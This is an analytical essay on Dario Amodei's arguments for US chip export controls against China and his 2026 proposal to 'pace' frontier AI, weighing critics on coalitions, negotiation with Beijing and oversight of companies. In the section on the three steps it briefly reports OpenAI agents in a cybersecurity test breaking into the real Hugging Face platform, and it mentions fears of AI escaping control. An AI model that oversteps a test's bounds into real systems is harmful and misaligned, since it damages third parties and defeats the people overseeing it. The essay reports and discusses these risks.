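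Anthropic's paper adds a better answer, which is that finding efficiencies takes compute because researchers have to run many experiments to learn which ideas work. A lab with more chips also gains more from each efficiency. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a lab with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective computing power once it learns the method. DeepSeek published much of what it found, so other labs can learn from it.

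The results since then are mixed. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "surprising" that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute the makers of closed models had. Scarcity may have improved Chinese engineering, or Chinese labs may have copied well. Either way, the labs do not seem to welcome the scarcity. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint.

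### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, because controls that slow Chinese labs also protect it from cheaper competitors. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Controls may also leave more chips for buyers in the US, since Nvidia can barely meet American demand.

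Amodei answers that the controls are "not a way to duck the competition", because American companies will still need better models to win. He thinks many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American AI leadership are greatly overstated. He describes its staff as smart, curious researchers and doesn't see them as adversaries, but he worries that they answer to an authoritarian government. This position is coherent, but he still has a commercial interest in the controls, and someone who wanted protection from competitors could make the same argument.

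A motive is a reason to check Amodei's facts, especially those only he can supply, such as Sonnet's training cost and its results on Anthropic's internal tests, but it does not make his argument wrong. Outsiders can estimate how many chips Huawei makes without relying on Anthropic. People on the other side also have interests. Nvidia sells the chips, and its co-founder Jensen Huang has argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are donors, though it says donations do not influence its findings.

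### The chip forecast against the record

Amodei was right that China's own chips would not compete soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s, which puts Huawei's at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. Anthropic also cites 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. Anthropic's figures match McGuire's high case, which assumes that Huawei makes far more chips than most analysts expect. His middle case gives Huawei under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

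Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing. It lacks high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip, and its Chinese manufacturer cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Losing American competitors has helped Huawei's sales, and Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, but it cannot make enough chips to benefit fully from the extra demand. The evidence for export controls is therefore stronger for memory and chipmaking machines than for the finished chips that Amodei wrote about.

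His forecast about the total number of chips has fared worse. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million). Read literally, the forecast was wrong, because China has millions of chips. But many companies share them, while OpenAI alone has the equivalent of about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI. Amodei should have asked how many chips one Chinese project could use, though that is harder to measure and depends partly on whether Beijing decides to pool them.

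Smuggling was also larger than Amodei expected. He wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but that even $10 billion is hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Amodei's figures imply a price of $20,000 a chip, so 660,000 would cost about $13 billion. The true sum may be lower, because newer chips give more compute for the money. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

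Chinese companies could also rent access to chips they were barred from buying. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because the controls covered sales but not remote use.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, does not require smuggled chips. Anthropic says that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' outputs. In 2025 Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had done this, but by 2026 Anthropic described distillation and access to restricted chips as the two ways Chinese labs keep up. Anthropic has a stake in this claim, although OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint about distillation. Chip controls limit distillation only indirectly, by restricting the compute a lab needs to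 train on the copied outputs.

The United States only briefly followed the policy Amodei wanted. He had asked Washington to ban the H20. The Trump administration effectively stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 but reversed this in the summer, and in December it approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the official in charge of export controls had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

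In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened policy again with a rule on chip sales to foreign data centres, which TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes as closing the rental loophole. The next day Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling H200s in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia still had US approval to sell them, so it could reverse the decision.

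### How far behind are Chinese models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind closed models on December 3. He counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of AI ability. By this method the gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, so the leading Chinese models were no further behind in late 2026 than when Amodei wrote.

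The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Results also vary by test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at developing ways to exploit them.

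Each of these numbers is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, but they measure different things. Raschka and Barry compare open-weight models with closed ones, while Anthropic compares countries. A Chinese lab may keep its best model closed, in which case China is closer than the open-weight figures suggest. But American labs hold back models too, which makes the true gap larger. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, so public benchmarks may also understate the gap. Anthropic's figure is a target for 2028 and isn't tied to a particular benchmark.

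Amodei's fourfold rate gives a rough idea of the compute gap such a lead would need. A lab with a tenth of the budget behind a rival's model can match that model once costs have fallen tenfold. If its budget stays flat,

lag in years = ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(4).

If the lab doubles its budget every year, the 4 becomes an 8. This calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that both sides learn of new methods at the same time.

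| Leader's compute advantage | Lag if the follower's budget stays flat | Lag if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 13 months |
| 16 times | 24 months | 16 months |

Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If the largest training runs differed by the same ratio, the lead would be 14 to 21 months, so Anthropic's target is not absurd. But the United States already has about seven times China's compute by Epoch's count, which should give it a lead of 11 to 17 months by the same formula. Most measured gaps are much smaller. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says one reason is that American chips are spread over many competing companies and other uses. Distillation and published research probably account for much of the rest, and tighter chip controls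 would do little about the research.

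## Whether the coalition can cooperate with China and keep its own members democratic

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that American companies use part of their lead over China to work on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He also wanted the US government to seek some coordination with China while keeping its chip controls. Critics doubt that a coalition built to outcompete China can also bargain with it, and they ask who would restrain the coalition's own governments and companies.

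### The three steps

Two developments persuaded Amodei to ask for a slowdown. Since roughly the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he feared this could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Then OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. He worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

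He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he writes, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once. Its evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
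2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Competitors who agree to hold back may break competition law, so Amodei wants a narrow antitrust waiver from Washington. Constantin points out that the EU abolished such individual exemptions in 2004.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

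Altman agreed within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He said that pacing would have drawbacks but was worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*). Elon Musk and Hassabis also endorsed the essay, though Hassabis thought the details needed work (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). But by October OpenAI had stopped pressing for chip controls, so the two companies agreed more about slowing down than about what to withhold from China.

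### How much slowing a lead allows

Amodei writes that the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If these companies slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead and run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

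The ceiling is low. Suppose American labs slow down while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead then lasts for

lead ÷ (1 − American speed as a share of Chinese speed).

If American labs slow to half speed, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. They make six months' worth of progress in that time, so they gain six months for safety work. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but gains the same six months, because the time gained always equals the lead.

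Amodei says he needs a year or two. Anthropic estimated in May that the American lead was "at least several months," which is probably not enough. For him to get that time, either chip controls would have to stretch the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, or China would have to slow down too, which is the plan's third step and may be its hardest.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that any slowdown helps Beijing. Amodei's ceiling is meant to prevent this. Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat too, because those that learn from American models and published research would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers another reply, estimating that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American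 advantage in compute. But that estimate excludes an outright pause, and Amodei's pacing would set American labs back more than ordinary safety rules would.

The ceiling creates a worse problem if the lead disappears, because it then allows no slowing at all, however dangerous the models are. Yet Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These two rules conflict when the race is close and the models are dangerous, the case that worries Tegmark most.

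Applying the ceiling also requires measuring the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and trained engineers, and a high benchmark score does not give a country the capacity to build drones. The choice of test could double the permitted slowdown, because in late 2026 the leading open-weight models were about twice as far behind in cybersecurity as in general ability.

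Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it would obey Beijing. This criticism is less fair, because Amodei's warning covers both a Chinese project that loses control of its AI and one that keeps it. Bauschard's better point is that a very large American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and might tempt it to attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development.

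### Bargaining while competing

In the entente strategy, Amodei expected rivals to give up the contest once the coalition was clearly stronger. The same reasoning suggests that a lead would make a more limited agreement easier to reach. A country that can't win gives up less by accepting limits, and the leading country can wait for good terms.

But the leading country still has to offer something. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to get a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. Such a threat works only if the United States would drop it once China agreed. Amodei wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so in return for restraint China would get a lower risk of disaster but no chips. The lower risk would matter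 much to Beijing only if it already thinks the risk is high.

The first Chinese reactions to Amodei's plan to slow AI were hostile. China's commerce ministry took it as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

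Xiang describes the plan accurately, but countries can compete and bargain at the same time. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei himself mentions, led the United States and the Soviet Union to sign SALT I in 1972, while Western governments were restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. By then, however, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, which made limits attractive to both sides. SALT is therefore a good precedent for negotiating under export controls, but it offers little support for the idea that a country can negotiate such limits from far ahead.

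In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci argues that Amodei's language makes cooperation with China harder. He says Beijing is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". He also says such language makes the Western public less willing to cooperate, citing a study as support. The study is weak evidence about whether governments can reach a deal, because he doesn't name it or describe its design, and he acknowledges that it dealt with the public rather than political leaders.

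### The hotline and the accord

Later in September, President Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit. Amodei writes in Part 2 that the White House took steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China and to encourage further cooperation. Beijing was therefore willing to agree to something within weeks of denouncing the essay, which counts against Falcucci's prediction. This is weak evidence, though, because Trump was doing the negotiating and a hotline doesn't require either country to slow down.

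The hotline fits Falcucci's positive advice better. He suggested starting from dangers that both sides recognise, and an AI accident is one. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News the two countries could probably also agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons. Such agreements can lead to larger ones, but slowly. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took nine more years to reach SALT I. Nobody has yet tested whether Beijing would accept limits that left it behind.

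Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to his first step, embedded evaluators, across the industry, so the idea has official support, at least on paper. He evidently did not think the accord was enough, because in the same essay he asked Congress for a law that would require evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

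In that essay Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By December he was saying that a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, although he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

### Limits on democratic governments

Amodei doesn't unconditionally trust democracies with powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger among those who might use AI to seize power, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

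Amodei rules out using AI for mass surveillance of a country's own citizens or for mass propaganda aimed at them. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may have legitimate defensive uses but need strict oversight. He also suggests new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, because existing law was not written for a government that could record and analyse every conversation held in public.

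The outside testing that Amodei proposed in June would add limits on companies. It would cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and the ability to automate research that would make those risks worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the essay presents the state as both a protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. This is a difficulty for Amodei because he wants to give new powers to the same government he wants to restrain.

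Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was the first test of limits on the government's use of AI. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. It kept its limits despite the penalty, but a limit that exists only in a contract is weak if the government can punish one supplier and hire another.

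The Pentagon also had a democratic argument that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and nobody elected Amodei. The best answer is for Congress to write the limits into law. Even then, somebody would have to check that the armed forces obeyed them. Shultz reports that in June Amodei said he had no idea whether Claude had played a role in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

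The second test came in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Export controls restrict what foreigners can get, but Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Amodei had asked that same month for the government to have the power to block models. It already had a cruder version of that power, which it could use without the independent testing he proposed.

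The order also damages the case for the coalition. Amodei wants to attract countries by sharing AI's benefits with them, but users in allied democracies lost access to the models along with everyone else. The French or Japanese government, for example, could reasonably conclude that it needs its own AI or an open-weight model that Washington cannot switch off, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

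### Gulf money

The Gulf monarchies also test the coalition's commitment to democracy. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI chips in Abu Dhabi, as the first partnership under OpenAI for Countries. The United Arab Emirates has no competitive national elections and bans political parties. The project makes strategic sense because it ties a rich country to American rather than Chinese suppliers, but it fits a coalition of American partners better than a coalition of democracies.

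Amodei has criticised large data centres in such countries, but he has been willing to take their money. In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined an Anthropic funding round that September.

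Amodei distinguished between taking money and handing over part of the AI supply chain. The distinction is partly sound, because a shareholder with a small stake cannot seize chips, whereas a government can seize a data centre on its own territory. But a company that expects to need more money from an investor has a reason not to offend it, and Amodei wants his coalition to judge whether governments like these use AI for repression.

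### Is a coalition of democracies too small?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for binding rules but objects to the coalition itself, arguing that the risks do not stop at its borders. A biological weapon designed with AI, for example, would threaten people everywhere. He adds that verification requires access to the places where the risks are, including those outside the coalition, and that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants a United Nations process on verification, with a central role in setting standards for the countries most exposed to AI's dangers.

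Ryan himself raises the counter-argument that in 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. He concludes that governments should start work on verification early, but the example also supports Amodei. If a universal agreement can take a decade and then fail, a small group of willing countries should not wait for it before setting common safety rules.

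Small groups have worked alongside universal treaties before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, began in 1975 with seven countries, including the Soviet Union. An AI group modelled on it would include China from the start, at least for rules about accidents and biological weapons. Amodei's third step, which he proposed three months after Ryan wrote, moves in that direction but still gives poorer countries little say.

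### Who checks the companies?

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks Amodei is sincere but should not set the pace of frontier AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei asks the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, he expects evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned large fees from Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

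Karpf has a practical worry about evaluators' pay. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money may come from people invested in the company. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

Amodei has asked for more than self-regulation, which is the best reply to Karpf. In September he wanted governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and Anthropic's policy chief called for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that in November Amodei added that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Karpf's description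 does fit the arrangement in place until Congress acts, under which Anthropic can withdraw the evaluators' access whenever it likes.

A legal mandate would not solve the problem of pay unless it also changed who employs the evaluators. Banking is a model for this too. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, charges them fees but hires and pays its own examiners.
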